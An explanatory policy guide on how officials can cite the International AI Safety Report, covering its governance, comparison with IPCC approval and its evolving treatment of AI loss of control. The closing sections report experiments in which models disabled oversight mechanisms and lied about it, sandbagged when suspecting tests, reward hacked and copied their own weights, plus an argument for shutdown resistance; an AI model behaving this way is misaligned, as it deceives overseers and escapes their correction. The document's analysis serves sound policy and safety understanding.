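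The disclaimer has moved slightly the other way. In 2024 and January 2025 it said that the Report "does not represent" the views of the Chair, of any individual contributor or of any supporting government. Taken literally, this meant that no page represented the Chair's views, which is hard to believe because he had the final say over the wording. The 2026 version says that the Report "does not necessarily represent" those views. This allows for a government agreeing with the Report, but it gives an official no grounds for saying that her own government does.

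The table applies all this to sentences that an official might want to use about the 2026 edition.

| Sentence | Is it true? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Governments at the Bletchley summit asked for this series." | Yes | They gave a mandate, which commits nobody to the contents. |
| "An expert nominated by our government sat on the panel that reviewed it." | Yes, if her country is on the list | The Panel read a consolidated draft. |
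| "Experts nominated by our government reviewed this." | Nearly | Each government nominated one person, and a seat on the Panel doesn't prove that its holder commented on the passage in question. |
| "Our government helped to write it." | No | The Chair's team wrote it, and the Panel gave feedback. |
| "Our government agrees with it." | Only if the government has said so elsewhere | Nomination is not endorsement. |
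| "Thirty countries accept that we could lose control of AI." | No | The process never asked countries for a position. |

The second sentence is the most useful of these, and it claims little enough that an official could defend it under hostile questioning. Australia's Department of Industry offers an example of how a government can word this. Its page on the edition by Bengio and colleagues names Australia's Panel member, Liming Zhu of the national science agency, and lists four Australian organisations that contributed. The page credits the writing to independent experts and reports their findings without stating that Australia accepts them.

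A minister's foreword comes closer to endorsement than a nomination does. Six ministers from four countries have signed forewords, which mostly praise the project. Michelle Donelan, for Britain, called the interim edition an unprecedented global effort. Clara Chappaz and Peter Kyle, writing jointly for France and Britain in January 2025, called their edition a landmark and added that experts still disagreed about where AI was heading. In 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, described the Report as "an essential tool". India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, came closer to adopting a finding as his own, writing that the world's frameworks for managing AI risk are immature and that the evidence has significant gaps.

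Of the six, only South Korea's Lee Jong-Ho mentioned AI systems exceeding human control, and he presented it as a possibility that causes concern. Korean officials therefore have a signed statement on the subject from one of their own ministers, which French and Indian officials lack. The statement dates from 2024, and Lee has since left office.

### British staff and company reviewers

The procedure keeps governments from voting on the text, but a government could still influence it by running the Secretariat. The January 2025 edition listed ten people in the Secretariat, eight from Britain's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and two from Mila. The 2026 edition listed fourteen, nine from the British institute and five from Mila. The British institute's staff work for the government, and Mila is an institute that the Chair advises.

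Much of the Secretariat's work is administrative, such as arranging meetings and checking quality. Collating the Panel's comments and coordinating the edits is more delicate, because a remark from the Kenyan or Brazilian nominee can reach the writers through staff who mostly work for another state, and the prominence a comment gets in the collated summary can affect what happens to it. Under the rules, the Secretariat also advises the Chair on making the text "suitable for a policy audience", which could cover many choices of wording. These arrangements give an official outside Britain a reason not to claim that her source has no connection with a government, though they are not evidence that anyone at the institute has distorted the text.

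The Report's "Crown owned" copyright line only establishes who owns the text, which the Crown has released under a licence that lets anyone copy and reuse it with attribution. The Chair's authority over the wording comes from the procedures and doesn't depend on who holds the copyright.

Britain has agreed with the other participating countries to provide the Secretariat until they find a long-term international home. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, had argued for something like this. It wanted a separate international body, led mainly by independent scientists, to continue assessments like the British-led one, with more countries involved and a permanent institution behind it. It considered the UN as a host but worried that having one organisation run both this assessment and a broader one might make this one slower and less focused. Carnegie is not disinterested,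 since one of its staff was a senior adviser to both full editions and another helped write the 2026 one. But its proposal is a useful answer to a colleague who dismisses the Report as British, because it would have changed the hosting arrangement and kept scientists in charge.

The British government has made a stronger claim for the January 2025 edition, stating on its page for the report that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". In the same paragraph, it says that industry and civil society leaders gave valuable input, which the Chair and writers considered and included where needed. Input that ends up in the text is influence, though of an ordinary and mostly helpful kind, and the Panel's comments are influence from government nominees. An official would do better to say that no company or government had the final say, because the acknowledgements don't contradict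 that.

Those acknowledgements have grown. For the interim edition, Bengio kept out private sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest, except for a Sony executive whom Japan had nominated. In the Chair's note, he called for evidence from companies for the next edition because they drive the technology and do much of the research on its risks. Fourteen companies reviewed the January 2025 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Eighteen reviewed the 2026 edition. OpenAI had joined the list and Zhipu had left it, so it no longer included a Chinese company. The separate list of civil society reviewers includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry.

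It is unclear which way company reviewers would push a section on loss of control. A firm might want to play down a danger that invites regulation, or it might welcome the suggestion that its products are almost too powerful to control. The Report does not include the reviewers' comments, so an official can't check. She can rely only on the fact that the companies reviewed the Report and others wrote it.

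The 2024 rules also promise transparency about contributors' interests. The published lists give an affiliation beside most names but no information on grants or shareholdings. They show, for example, that Charlotte Stix, one of the writers of the 2026 edition, works at Apollo Research, but not that Apollo tests AI models for deceptive behaviour and has companies among its clients.

### Bengio as Chair and as advocate

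The largest question about independence concerns the Chair, Bengio, who has campaigned on the risks that the Report assesses. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and the statement on extinction risk that García Martínez shows to parliamentarians. In June 2025, between the two full editions, he founded LawZero, which is trying to build an AI system that understands and predicts the world without pursuing goals of its own. It started with about $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. By February 2026 the Canadian government was reportedly discussing further support on a much larger scale.

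A critic could argue that LawZero exists because Bengio believes AI agents may escape human control, and that its donors presumably give money because they find this plausible. Yet Bengio also has the final say over a government-commissioned text on the same question. On this view, disclaimers can't separate the two roles, because he can't set aside his conviction when he moves from one to the other.

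It is hard to find a named critic who has made this case against the Report in print. The closest thing in the Report itself is Seoighe's note about tone, and he didn't attribute the tone to the Chair's opinions. The scarcity of published critics may mean the objection has little support, or only that people who hold it prefer to ignore the Report. Officials should still expect to hear it, since the facts behind it are public and easy to find.

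Bengio tries to keep his roles as researcher and chair of the Report separate. In an interview with Transformer, he made clear that he was speaking as a researcher when he argued for an international agreement. He did not specify his role when he said that slow progress on managing risks leaves it up to policymakers, and he was there to talk about the Report. That remark is far from a policy recommendation, but it is less neutral than the Report, which carefully avoids taking a side on whether to act early or wait.

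Other people could challenge what Bengio wrote, which partly answers the objection. Over 100 experts read or worked on the 2026 edition. When a nominee thought the interim edition too negative, Bengio printed the criticism under the nominee's name. An advocate who wanted to control the message would have had reason to leave it out, although Bengio's own rules required him to offer the space.

Another part is that the panel includes sceptics as well as people who share the Chair's fears. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, has been a senior adviser to all three editions, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor helped to write both full editions. The two are well known for arguing that AI is a normal technology that people can keep under control. Daron Acemoglu, an economist who doubts the grander forecasts of AI's effects, advised on both full editions. The advisers also include Geoffrey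 Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned about loss of control for years.

This reply has limits, because the Chair chose the sceptics as well as the others. The 2024 rules offered printed dissent only to Panel members, so Narayanan and Kapoor had no guarantee of a footnote if they disagreed. The contributor lists also don't show who wrote which section, so being listed doesn't prove that either man accepts the pages on loss of control. Nor do the lists cover the whole range of opinion. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and has long dismissed fears of AI escaping human control, is on none of them, though they don't show whether he was invited.

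A biased Chair would also have more room to slant the report's scope than its wording. Reviewers can catch an overstatement by checking the reference, but it is much harder to show that a report should have covered eight risks or thirteen, or that loss of control deserved five pages instead of eight. In the Chair's favour, loss of control was included before he narrowed the list of risks, and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments did sign, had already raised the subject.

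A more practical problem for officials is that the Chair still makes public statements about loss of control. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* quotes him in September 2026 as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel. He said researchers had long warned that loss of control could follow when an AI system has a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He added that all three had come together that summer in a real system, referring to the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The 2026 edition of the Report, written before that summer, says current systems lack the capabilities for a loss-of-control scenario. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because conditions that could lead to an outcome may not produce it. But a listener will find the Chair's statement much more alarming. An official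 who wants to use both should attribute them separately, because the Panel on which her government's nominee sat reviewed only the Report.

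## How the Report's design differs from the IPCC's

The Report and the IPCC's reports both assess existing research and stay neutral on policy, but the Report doesn't carry the kind of government agreement that a climate assessment does. Governments control an IPCC report at the start and again at the end, whereas they don't control the Report at either point. An official could easily miss this difference when reading the UK government's press release *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*. The release, from February 2024, when the government published the Report's rules, called them "inspired by best practice in similar initiatives such as those of the IPCC". It also quoted Bengio promising that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand" in writing the Report.

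The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. Its members are governments, and any country in the UN or the WMO can take part. Raman, in *Contentious issues at the Berlin climate change meeting*, puts the membership at 195.

The Report looks more like an earlier body, the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, than like the IPCC. The group had seven members, ran from 1986 to 1990 and is little remembered now. *Aspiring to consensus* (Skea, 2025), a set of slides by the IPCC's current chair, describes the group and cites one of its historians, who concluded that a panel's size has to match the complexity of its problem. The Report, with over 100 experts, does better on that count, but the group's fate suggests that good scientists and respectable sponsors are not always enough to hold governments' attention.

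### From the outline to the approved summary

Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC 2013), experts meet to draft an outline of a report, and member governments then decide whether they want the report and agree its scope, timetable and budget. Governments sometimes use this stage to keep a subject out. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, which draws on observation of IPCC sessions from 2014 to 2022, mentions resistance from oil-producing countries to the term "fossil fuel". Governments can also stall. According to Skea, by May 2025 they had agreed the outlines of the Seventh Assessment's three main volumes but had failed in three sessions to agree a timetable.

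Governments and accredited observer organisations nominate authors for the IPCC's reports. Each of the IPCC's three working groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and the reduction of emissions, has an elected bureau that chooses from the nominees and may add other experts. The bureau has to aim for a range of views and a mix of new and experienced authors from richer and poorer countries. More than 800 authors and review editors from 85 countries worked on the Fifth Assessment, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). A much narrower group drafts the summaries. *The Politics of Approval*, a chapter on how the IPCC writes its reports, finds that 14 countries supplied 60% of the summary authors in the Fifth and Sixth Assessments, and that the United States, Germany and Britain alone supplied a third.

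The authors then write two full drafts. Experts comment on the first, and experts and governments comment on the second. Governments then comment once more, on the summary alone. The authors must reply in writing to every comment on the two drafts, and the IPCC later publishes the drafts, comments and replies. The IPCC (2024) counts 206,478 comments on the Sixth Assessment, published between 2021 and 2023. About 61,500 were on the first drafts, 131,000 were on the second drafts (including the only reviewed draft of the closing Synthesis Report), and 14,000 came from the round reserved for governments.

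IPCC authors express uncertainty in a fixed vocabulary. They can rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on how strong the evidence is and how far it agrees. When they can estimate an outcome's probability, they use a likelihood scale from exceptionally unlikely to virtually certain. Each term stands for a range of probabilities, so "likely" means a chance of at least 66%. For example, the Sixth Assessment judged it likely that warming would exceed 1.5°C this century if governments did only what they had pledged before the 2021 climate summit. The vocabulary can also become unwieldy, as in Skea's example of a 2014 sentence about emission paths that were "at least about as likely as not" to keep warming below 2°C.

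The last step is approval of the Summary for Policymakers, which condenses a volume of more than 1,000 pages into about 30. Staff project the text on a screen and delegates go through it line by line, while authors on the podium judge whether each change still fits the science. A session usually takes a week. According to a second fact sheet (IPCC, 2024), the process is meant to end in agreement among the participating governments, whose endorsement underpins the report's authority.

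Governments give the chapters behind the summary a weaker form of agreement, called acceptance. They accept that the chapters present a comprehensive, objective and balanced view, but they don't discuss them line by line, and the cover must carry the words "not approved in detail". An official who cites a chapter of an IPCC report is therefore citing text that her government has accepted without agreeing to the wording.

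The IPCC took some years to settle on line-by-line approval. In 1990, delegates from 35 countries approved the first summary of the physical science in three days, with environmental campaigners and oil and coal lobbyists present and able to suggest wording. A session on the synthesis of the whole assessment finished a day late, at four in the morning, with most delegates on the podium shouting at each other. The IPCC then wrote a consensus rule into its principles, and by 1993 its procedures called for line-by-line approval.

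### The two designs compared

The table takes the Report's side from its 2024 rules and from the published editions.

| | The Report | The IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The Chair decides the final wording and governments approve nothing | Governments approve the summary line by line and accept the chapters as a whole |
| Choice of authors | The Chair appoints them | An elected bureau chooses, largely from lists that governments and observers supply |
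| Review comments | Absent from the published editions | Public after release, with drafts and replies |
| Uncertainty | Writers should describe disagreement and weak evidence, with no fixed scale | Fixed scales for confidence and likelihood |
| Cycle | About a year between full editions, with Key Updates in between | Six years or more between full assessments |
| Legal basis | A summit's request and a British commission | Decisions of two UN bodies, and rules that governments adopted |
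| Secretariat | Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila | An office in Geneva that the WMO hosts, and a support unit for each working group |

An official who hears complaints that the British run the Report might expect a bigger difference than the last row shows. Individual governments also host and pay for the IPCC's support units, and *The Politics of Approval* describes how a host gains contacts and inside knowledge of the process. But other governments can correct a slant in an IPCC summary when they meet to approve it. If British staff slanted the Report, only the Chair and his writers could stop them.

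The legal basis matters mostly because it affects how long each will last. The IPCC would probably continue if any one government lost interest, but the Report might end if the UK government did. An official who builds a department's risk procedures around the Report may therefore have no later edition to cite.

An official filling in a risk register may need a number for the likelihood of loss of control. The Report's writers must state where experts agree and explain where they don't, but no rule ties a word such as "likely" to a probability. The IPCC's scales might not help the official much either. IPCC authors assign a likelihood only when the evidence allows it, and for loss of control they would probably give only a "low confidence" rating, which the official could quote but which isn't a number.

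The IPCC is plainly better than the Report on review comments. A sceptic can look up whether IPCC authors ignored an objection, but may not find out who made it. The IPCC's *Comments on the Final Draft Summary for Policymakers*, from the 2014 assessment of ways to cut emissions, is 310 pages long, and according to *The Politics of Approval* the IPCC removed the country's name from most of the entries.

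The IPCC relies mainly on peer-reviewed research and has a separate procedure for other sources. The Report's rules, published by the UK government, say writers may use sources that have not been peer reviewed, because the field is "developing at pace". This lets them cite a laboratory's test results weeks after release, but it also makes it easy for critics to challenge any footnote by asking whether its source was peer reviewed.

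### One sentence in two procedures

No government can hold up an edition of the Report to remove a sentence it dislikes. Suppose the Report might include the sentence "Some experts think that loss of control of AI systems could end in human extinction." The Chair decides the scope, so he could leave the subject out from the start. If he keeps it, a writer drafts the sentence and the reviewers comment on it. A Panel member whose government dislikes the sentence can argue against it in a meeting, and the Secretariat might suggest milder words for a policy audience. The Chair might soften it to win agreement, perhaps by adding that other experts find this outcome implausible. But he can print the sentence if he wants to, and the Panel member can then get, at most, a printed note of dissent.

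The IPCC doesn't assess AI, but its record is a fairly good guide to what would happen if it did. Governments could start by keeping extinction out of the outline. If the authors wrote about it anyway, a delegation could later object that it was outside the mandate. Saudi Arabia did this in 2018, when it argued that passages on national climate pledges should be cut from a special report on 1.5°C of warming because governments had agreed to leave pledges out of the outline.

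During the reviews, a hostile government could comment on the sentence. The authors would have to reply and could keep the sentence, but they would also know to expect a dispute later. De Pryck thinks expecting such disputes may lead authors to censor themselves. The drafting team has to cut so much anyway that the sentence might then drop out of the summary without any government asking for its removal.

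If the sentence reached the approval session, it would appear on the screen and delegates could ask to speak. They might ask which experts it meant, how many there were, and whether it was a disguised call for regulation. If only a few delegations objected, the chair would send them to a "huddle", an informal talk with the authors at the back of the room. If many objected, he would set up a contact group, a separate meeting led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country, which can last for days. The authors might offer "severe and possibly irreversible harm" in place of "human extinction". If no wording satisfied everyone, the delegates could record their disagreement or agree to delete the sentence.

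The IPCC has recorded disagreements before. In its 2007 summary on cutting emissions, a footnote to a sentence on nuclear power reads, "Austria could not agree with this statement." But according to De Pryck, delegates don't like to see their country named in a summary and usually ask for their disagreement to be recorded in the minutes instead.

Governments can't easily force through a change that IPCC authors reject, because the IPCC would face severe criticism. John Broome, a philosopher who worked on the Fifth Assessment, has described how delegates came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice but became "suddenly more cooperative" when its authors threatened to resign. The authors could make the same threat over the extinction sentence, though presumably not over every sentence they cared about. If they lost, the sentence would disappear from the summary and stay in the chapter,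 where most ministers would never see it.

### What approval is worth to an official

In *UN climate report balances science and politics* (Ritter, 2014), Chris Field, who co-chaired one of the IPCC's working groups, explains why the IPCC's findings always seem so measured. He says scientists can move findings into or out of the summary, while governments can only move them out. A finding is therefore unlikely to become stronger during the approval session.

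If the extinction sentence survived this process, it would give officials strong political cover. An official in any participating country could tell a doubtful colleague that their own government had read the sentence and let it stand. The minister from the earlier example could answer when asked whether she agreed with the warning, because her government had already approved it. The Report can't provide this cover. Its Chair can keep a sentence that no government has accepted, which lets him be more candid, but officials who quote that sentence can cite only a group of experts, not a government.

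On a subject as contested as loss of control, an official has to weigh the protection of government approval against the risk that governments will delete the sentence she wants to cite. A blander sentence might still help her. A deletion could hurt her case because the IPCC publishes its drafts, and a colleague could tell the meeting that governments had considered the warning and removed it. One weakness of the Report is that its drafts are unpublished, so outsiders can't find out what the Chair removed.

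Governments can approve an IPCC text and still distance themselves from it. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of the report on 1.5°C but stated for the record that approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement" of all its findings. At the UN climate conference that December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a motion to welcome the report. The conference instead welcomed its "timely completion".

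Small countries also take less part in approving IPCC reports than large ones do. *The Politics of Approval* counts 177 countries that attended at least one of the sessions it examined on the IPCC's synthesis reports. Of these, 104 had a single delegate, who couldn't be in the main hall and in a contact group at once. In the sessions on the three main volumes of the Sixth Assessment, the EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions. A small state's approval of a sentence may therefore mean only that its one delegate didn't object.

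### What governments cut in Berlin

The best-documented dispute took place in April 2014, when representatives of 107 governments met in Berlin to approve the Fifth Assessment's summary on cutting emissions. The draft had graphs that grouped countries by income. Some developing countries wanted only two groups, developed and developing, as in the UN climate talks, where the division affects who must cut emissions and by how much. Jean-Pascal van Ypersele, an IPCC vice-chair, led 20 hours of backroom negotiation. The final summary left out the graphs.

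The governments also fought over a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions, had worked. The Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014) quotes Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group, regretting the lack of wider agreement on evaluations of past climate policies. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, compared the summary with a leaked draft and found that governments had deleted or changed parts of the draft. Some authors asked whether the summary had become one by policymakers instead of for them. Edenhofer said it had not, because it still rested firmly on the science and the underlying chapters kept everything that governments had cut.

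Saudi Arabia also opposed a statement that emissions must fall by 40 to 70 percent by 2050 to keep warming below 2°C, arguing that it prescribed a policy, but the range stayed in. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* relays an account of a similar dispute over the later Sixth Assessment synthesis, in which Finland wanted the summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, Saudi Arabia resisted, and the line was left out.

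The Berlin disputes were largely about responsibility: which countries had emitted most and whether their treaty had worked. *The Politics of Approval* attributes this to the UN climate negotiations, which many of the same governments continue inside the IPCC. AI has no comparable treaty negotiation, so delegates to an AI panel might at first have less to protect and might approve a general sentence about danger. A sentence identifying whose systems were hardest to control would be harder to agree on, because a few companies in the United States and China build most of the advanced ones. If treaty talks began, the approval sessions would probably become more contentious, just when officials most needed an agreed text.

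### The glacier error and the habit of caution

Government approval didn't prevent the IPCC's most embarrassing mistake, which was in an underlying volume that governments accept without going through it line by line. The 938-page volume on impacts in the 2007 assessment included poorly substantiated estimates of how fast the Himalayan glaciers were shrinking and when they would disappear. In January 2010 the IPCC's leaders publicly regretted that its standards of evidence had not been "applied properly".

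After the criticism, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. The council's August 2010 report recommended, among other things, better management, more openness about how the IPCC picked participants and evidence, a plan for communicating in a crisis, and more consistent language on uncertainty across the working groups. The IPCC adopted most of the recommendations that October. By June 2012 it had a protocol for handling errors, a conflict-of-interest policy and a new executive committee.

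The Report's 2024 rules include no procedure for handling errors, and their only conflict-of-interest provision is a promise to be transparent about contributors' interests. If someone found a bad reference in the pages on loss of control, an official who had cited them would have no published procedure to point to, and the Chair would have to improvise a response while critics were already using the mistake.

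Research on the IPCC's record tends to suggest that it errs toward caution, although the glaciers gave critics grounds for calling it alarmist. In a 2013 paper, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues compared earlier projections of climate change with what happened later, and concluded that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They attributed much of this to scientists' own norms of restraint. De Pryck's survey of research on the approval sessions identifies pressure from governments as another cause. One study she cites describes summaries that end in "least-common denominator generalities", and another records early attempts by Saudi Arabia and the United States to shift attention to the remaining uncertainties.

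Skea's slides list how the IPCC has described human influence on the climate. In 1995 it said the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence". In the Sixth Assessment it said it was "unequivocal" that human influence had warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. This change could mean that the IPCC was too timid at first, or simply that the evidence improved. Comparing projections with outcomes, as Brysse and Oreskes did, is a fairer test of whether an assessment is too cautious, but nobody can apply it to loss of control because no such event has happened.

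If Brysse and her colleagues are right, freeing the writers from governments removes only one source of caution, and the Report may still understate the risk because its writers are scientists working under their own names. It may also overstate the risk, since they work under a Chair who has campaigned on the subject. A source that understates a risk puts the official who cites it in little danger, but it serves the public less well than an accurate one.

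### Whether AI should have an IPCC

The main argument for copying the IPCC is its standing with policymakers, and De Pryck counts government approval among the main reasons for that standing. The global assessments of biodiversity, and of the environment more generally, have since adopted similar government-approved summaries. Most government comments make the text clearer, and some help authors catch ideas that work only in theory. Campaign groups have used the IPCC's summaries as evidence in lawsuits over climate change. Approval also makes at least some people in each participating ministry read every line, which matters particularly for AI. An official who later raises loss of control would have colleagues who had already spent a week on the subject.

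An obvious objection to using the IPCC's design for AI is that it is slow. The Sixth Assessment cycle began with a special report in 2018 and was due to end with a synthesis in 2023 (Climate Service Center Germany, 2023). An AI assessment on a six-year timetable, starting from the Bletchley summit, would come out in late 2029. The last stage of the IPCC's process alone took about six months, from 11 October 2021, when it closed its collection of emission scenarios, to April 2022, when governments approved the summary that used them. The 2026 edition of the Report was published about two months after the latest evidence it used.

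Unsettled science doesn't by itself prevent governments from approving a summary. Climate science was also uncertain in 1990, and governments still approved summaries, some of them heavily hedged, using a method whose vocabulary includes terms for very low confidence. But climate scientists in 1990 already said they were certain that the greenhouse effect exists and that human emissions were adding to the gases that cause it. Research on loss of control has no comparable core of certain findings, and companies hold much of the relevant information. Delegates would be arguing over sentences on which the authors themselves disagreed, so objectors would usually find an author to support them.

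*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), by three academics with ties to Oxford, suggests a way to keep governments' commitment without giving each of them a veto. Independent experts would write a yearly report, and a council of 40 states would approve it, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote. The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it, and any state could add a footnote of dissent. The proposal allows a vote partly because AI moves so fast.

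Under this proposal, 27 of the 40 states would have to vote against the extinction sentence to remove it. A lone objector would get only a footnote, but the council's vote would give the rest of the text more government backing than the Report has. The final vote is the weak point, because if approval takes two-thirds, 14 states could block the whole report, and the experts might soften a sentence or two to avoid that. The General Assembly didn't adopt this design and in February 2026 appointed 40 experts as the UN Panel.

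De Pryck reports another proposal, made by several researchers for the IPCC itself, that governments keep the agreed summaries while separate bodies they can't influence take up the most controversial political questions. AI already has the independent body but not the government-approved summary. If states ever negotiate one, an official could cite it for whatever they agreed on and cite the Report for the points they took out.

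## What the Report says about loss of control

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that some experts "give credence to outcomes as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity". Delegates might strike such a sentence out of an IPCC summary, but no government had to approve this one, so it could stay in the Report and an official can cite it. One line about what some experts think won't be enough to make her case in a meeting, however. The fifth premise of the argument for preferring the Report was that it contains enough about loss of control to support her point.

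An official can cite the International AI Safety Report to support the point that serious researchers worry about loss of control and that governments should prepare for it, but not to support a claim that loss of control is likely or close, because the Report has never concluded either.

### How the wording has changed since 2024

The table compares the relevant passages in the three editions and the first Key Update. It leaves out the second Key Update, in which Bengio did not reassess the risk.

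| Edition | Definition | Could current systems cause it? | Expert opinion on likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | Society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents, even when they are clearly causing harm | No significant risk, by "broad agreement" | Implausible; likely; or unlikely but worth considering because it would be so severe |
| First full, January 2025 | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control" | No, by "broad consensus" | Implausible; likely; or of "modest" likelihood but worth attention because it would be so severe |
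| First Key Update, October 2025 | None for loss of control; "control" means being able to oversee a system after training and adjust or halt it | No overall judgment | None |
| Second full, February 2026 | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | No, they "lack the capabilities" | Implausible; or likely enough to merit attention because it could be so severe |

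The interim definition of loss of control depended on the word "meaningfully", which it left vague. The 2025 definition depended on whether there was a clear way to regain control. The definition in the 2026 section depends on how difficult regaining control would be, but the executive summary of that edition keeps the 2025 wording, so the edition contains two definitions.

The two definitions can give different answers. Suppose AI agents copy themselves onto thousands of rented servers, and the only remedy is to switch off a large cloud provider for a month. The way to regain control is clear but ruinously expensive, so the case fits the 2026 section's definition better than the summary's. Now suppose nobody knows how to stop a runaway agent for a day, until an engineer finds that cancelling one password stops it. This case fits the summary better, because there was no clear path to regaining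 control that day, though doing so proved easy. An official should quote the section's definition, since the evidence that follows it concerns scenarios of that severity. That definition is also harder to meet, so it would be difficult to accuse her of exaggerating.

The account of expert opinion has changed too. The middle group of experts thought the risk unlikely in the 2024 edition and of modest likelihood in the 2025 edition. The 2026 edition describes only two groups and no longer lists separately the experts who considered loss of control "likely to occur". This may reflect a change of opinion or just tighter editing. None of these passages gives the number of experts in each group, so an official can't cite them for what "most experts" think. In the interim edition, Bengio warned that expert opinion "cannot replace research", which is a fair criticism of all three accounts.

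The 2025 edition contains the only passage that comes near a forecast. Bengio wrote that if AI capabilities advanced extremely rapidly, nobody could rule out systems capable of causing loss of control within several years. If progress was slower, such systems were unlikely to appear in that time. He gave no figure for "extremely rapid" in the section on loss of control, so officials and sceptics can disagree about which scenario now applies.

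The interim report's section on loss of control mentioned extinction only by citing the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and noted that the statement did not refer explicitly to loss of control. The 2025 section cited the statement again, called loss of control one of the concerns behind it, and added that some experts gave credence to extinction as an outcome. The 2026 section keeps the experts' view but leaves out the statement. This helps an official a little, because Bengio, the Report's Chair, signed the statement, and critics can no longer object that the section relies on a text he endorsed.

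The 2026 section is also narrower than its predecessors. The 2025 edition distinguished active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions and stop checking them. The 2026 section covers the active kind and leaves similar concerns about over-reliance to the section on human autonomy. It also drops the earlier editions' reassuring comparison to computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. The 2025 edition is the better source for an official worried about passive loss of control, such as her ministry rubber-stamping whatever its software recommends.

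### The three conditions

In section 2.2.2 of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues set out three conditions for loss of control. AI systems would need capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gave them the opportunity.

The capabilities include planning and acting without supervision, deceiving and persuading people, predicting what people believe, evading monitoring and self-copying. Another is situational awareness, a system's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, such as clues that it is being tested. Experts disagree on which combination would be enough for loss of control. The 2025 edition had a similar list with ten entries, while the 2026 list has seven and is described as non-exhaustive. Hacking had its own entry in 2025, but the 2026 edition mentions it only in the text, as something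 that might help a system stop people from regaining control.

A system could have all these capabilities and never use them against anyone. Somebody might instruct it to, out of malice or from a belief that AI should be free of human control, but there is little evidence about how many people would want to do so or could. The more common worry is misalignment, a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what developers, users or society intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it can arise:

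- In goal misspecification, developers give a system an imperfect proxy for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on its answers made a system better at convincing human evaluators that it was correct, but no better at being correct.
- In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

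In the 2025 edition, Bengio gave a partial, theoretical explanation of why an AI system might resist shutdown. Some mathematical models suggest that a capable system pursuing almost any goal has an incentive to prevent interference, because its overseer might stop it from reaching the goal. He illustrated this with a researcher's remark about a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee, "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". He also cautioned that some of the key models wrongly assume that all ways of generalising from training are equally likely. The 2026 section omits the mathematical argument, so an official who is asked why a machine would ever resist being turned off will find a fuller answer in the 2025 edition.

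The deployment environment covers how critical the systems are that the AI interacts with, what resources it can reach, and what its operators permit it to do. An AI agent with access to cloud computing could rent more computers or copy itself elsewhere, while a customer service chatbot could not. Bengio and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to push companies towards granting more access and spending less on safeguards.

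Officials have the most influence over this condition. A ministry can't settle whether future systems will be deceptive, but it decides whether an AI tool may send payments or run code on its network. The UK parliamentarian who asked García Martínez what he could do about extinction risk might have got a more useful answer by asking what permissions AI tools should have.

Because loss of control requires all three conditions, a sceptic needs to deny only one of them. To use invented figures, if each condition had a one-in-two chance and the three were independent, the chance of all three would be one in eight. But the conditions probably aren't independent. Early evidence suggests that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback they get, and companies have more reason to give wide access to a capable system than to a weak one. So a sceptic who multiplies three small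 probabilities is likely to get too low an answer.

### What the laboratory evidence amounts to

Nearly all the evidence in section 2.2.2 comes from experiments. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and later made false statements about it. In a game, an AI player told another player that it had been silent because it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

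Several of the experiments examine how models respond to being tested. In the reasoning it writes out before answering, OpenAI's o3 model raised the possibility that an odd task was a test and considered doing badly on purpose. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous capabilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Models also "reward hack", which means finding a shortcut that scores well without doing the intended task. Developers have had some success in reducing this behaviour, but penalising it can also teach models to produce outputs that evade monitoring.

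There is less evidence that a system could survive an attempt to shut it down. In at least one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. But tested models could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud computers. The section's graph of such skills shows results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024.

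Bengio and colleagues largely accept the objection that researchers designed these situations to provoke bad behaviour. They write that current systems don't consistently show the relevant capabilities in deployment, and that models which misbehave in the laboratory typically "fail in basic ways or are detected". In the first Key Update, Bengio was at least as cautious, citing research that found models' ability to mislead evaluators was not yet sophisticated enough to cause harm in deployment.

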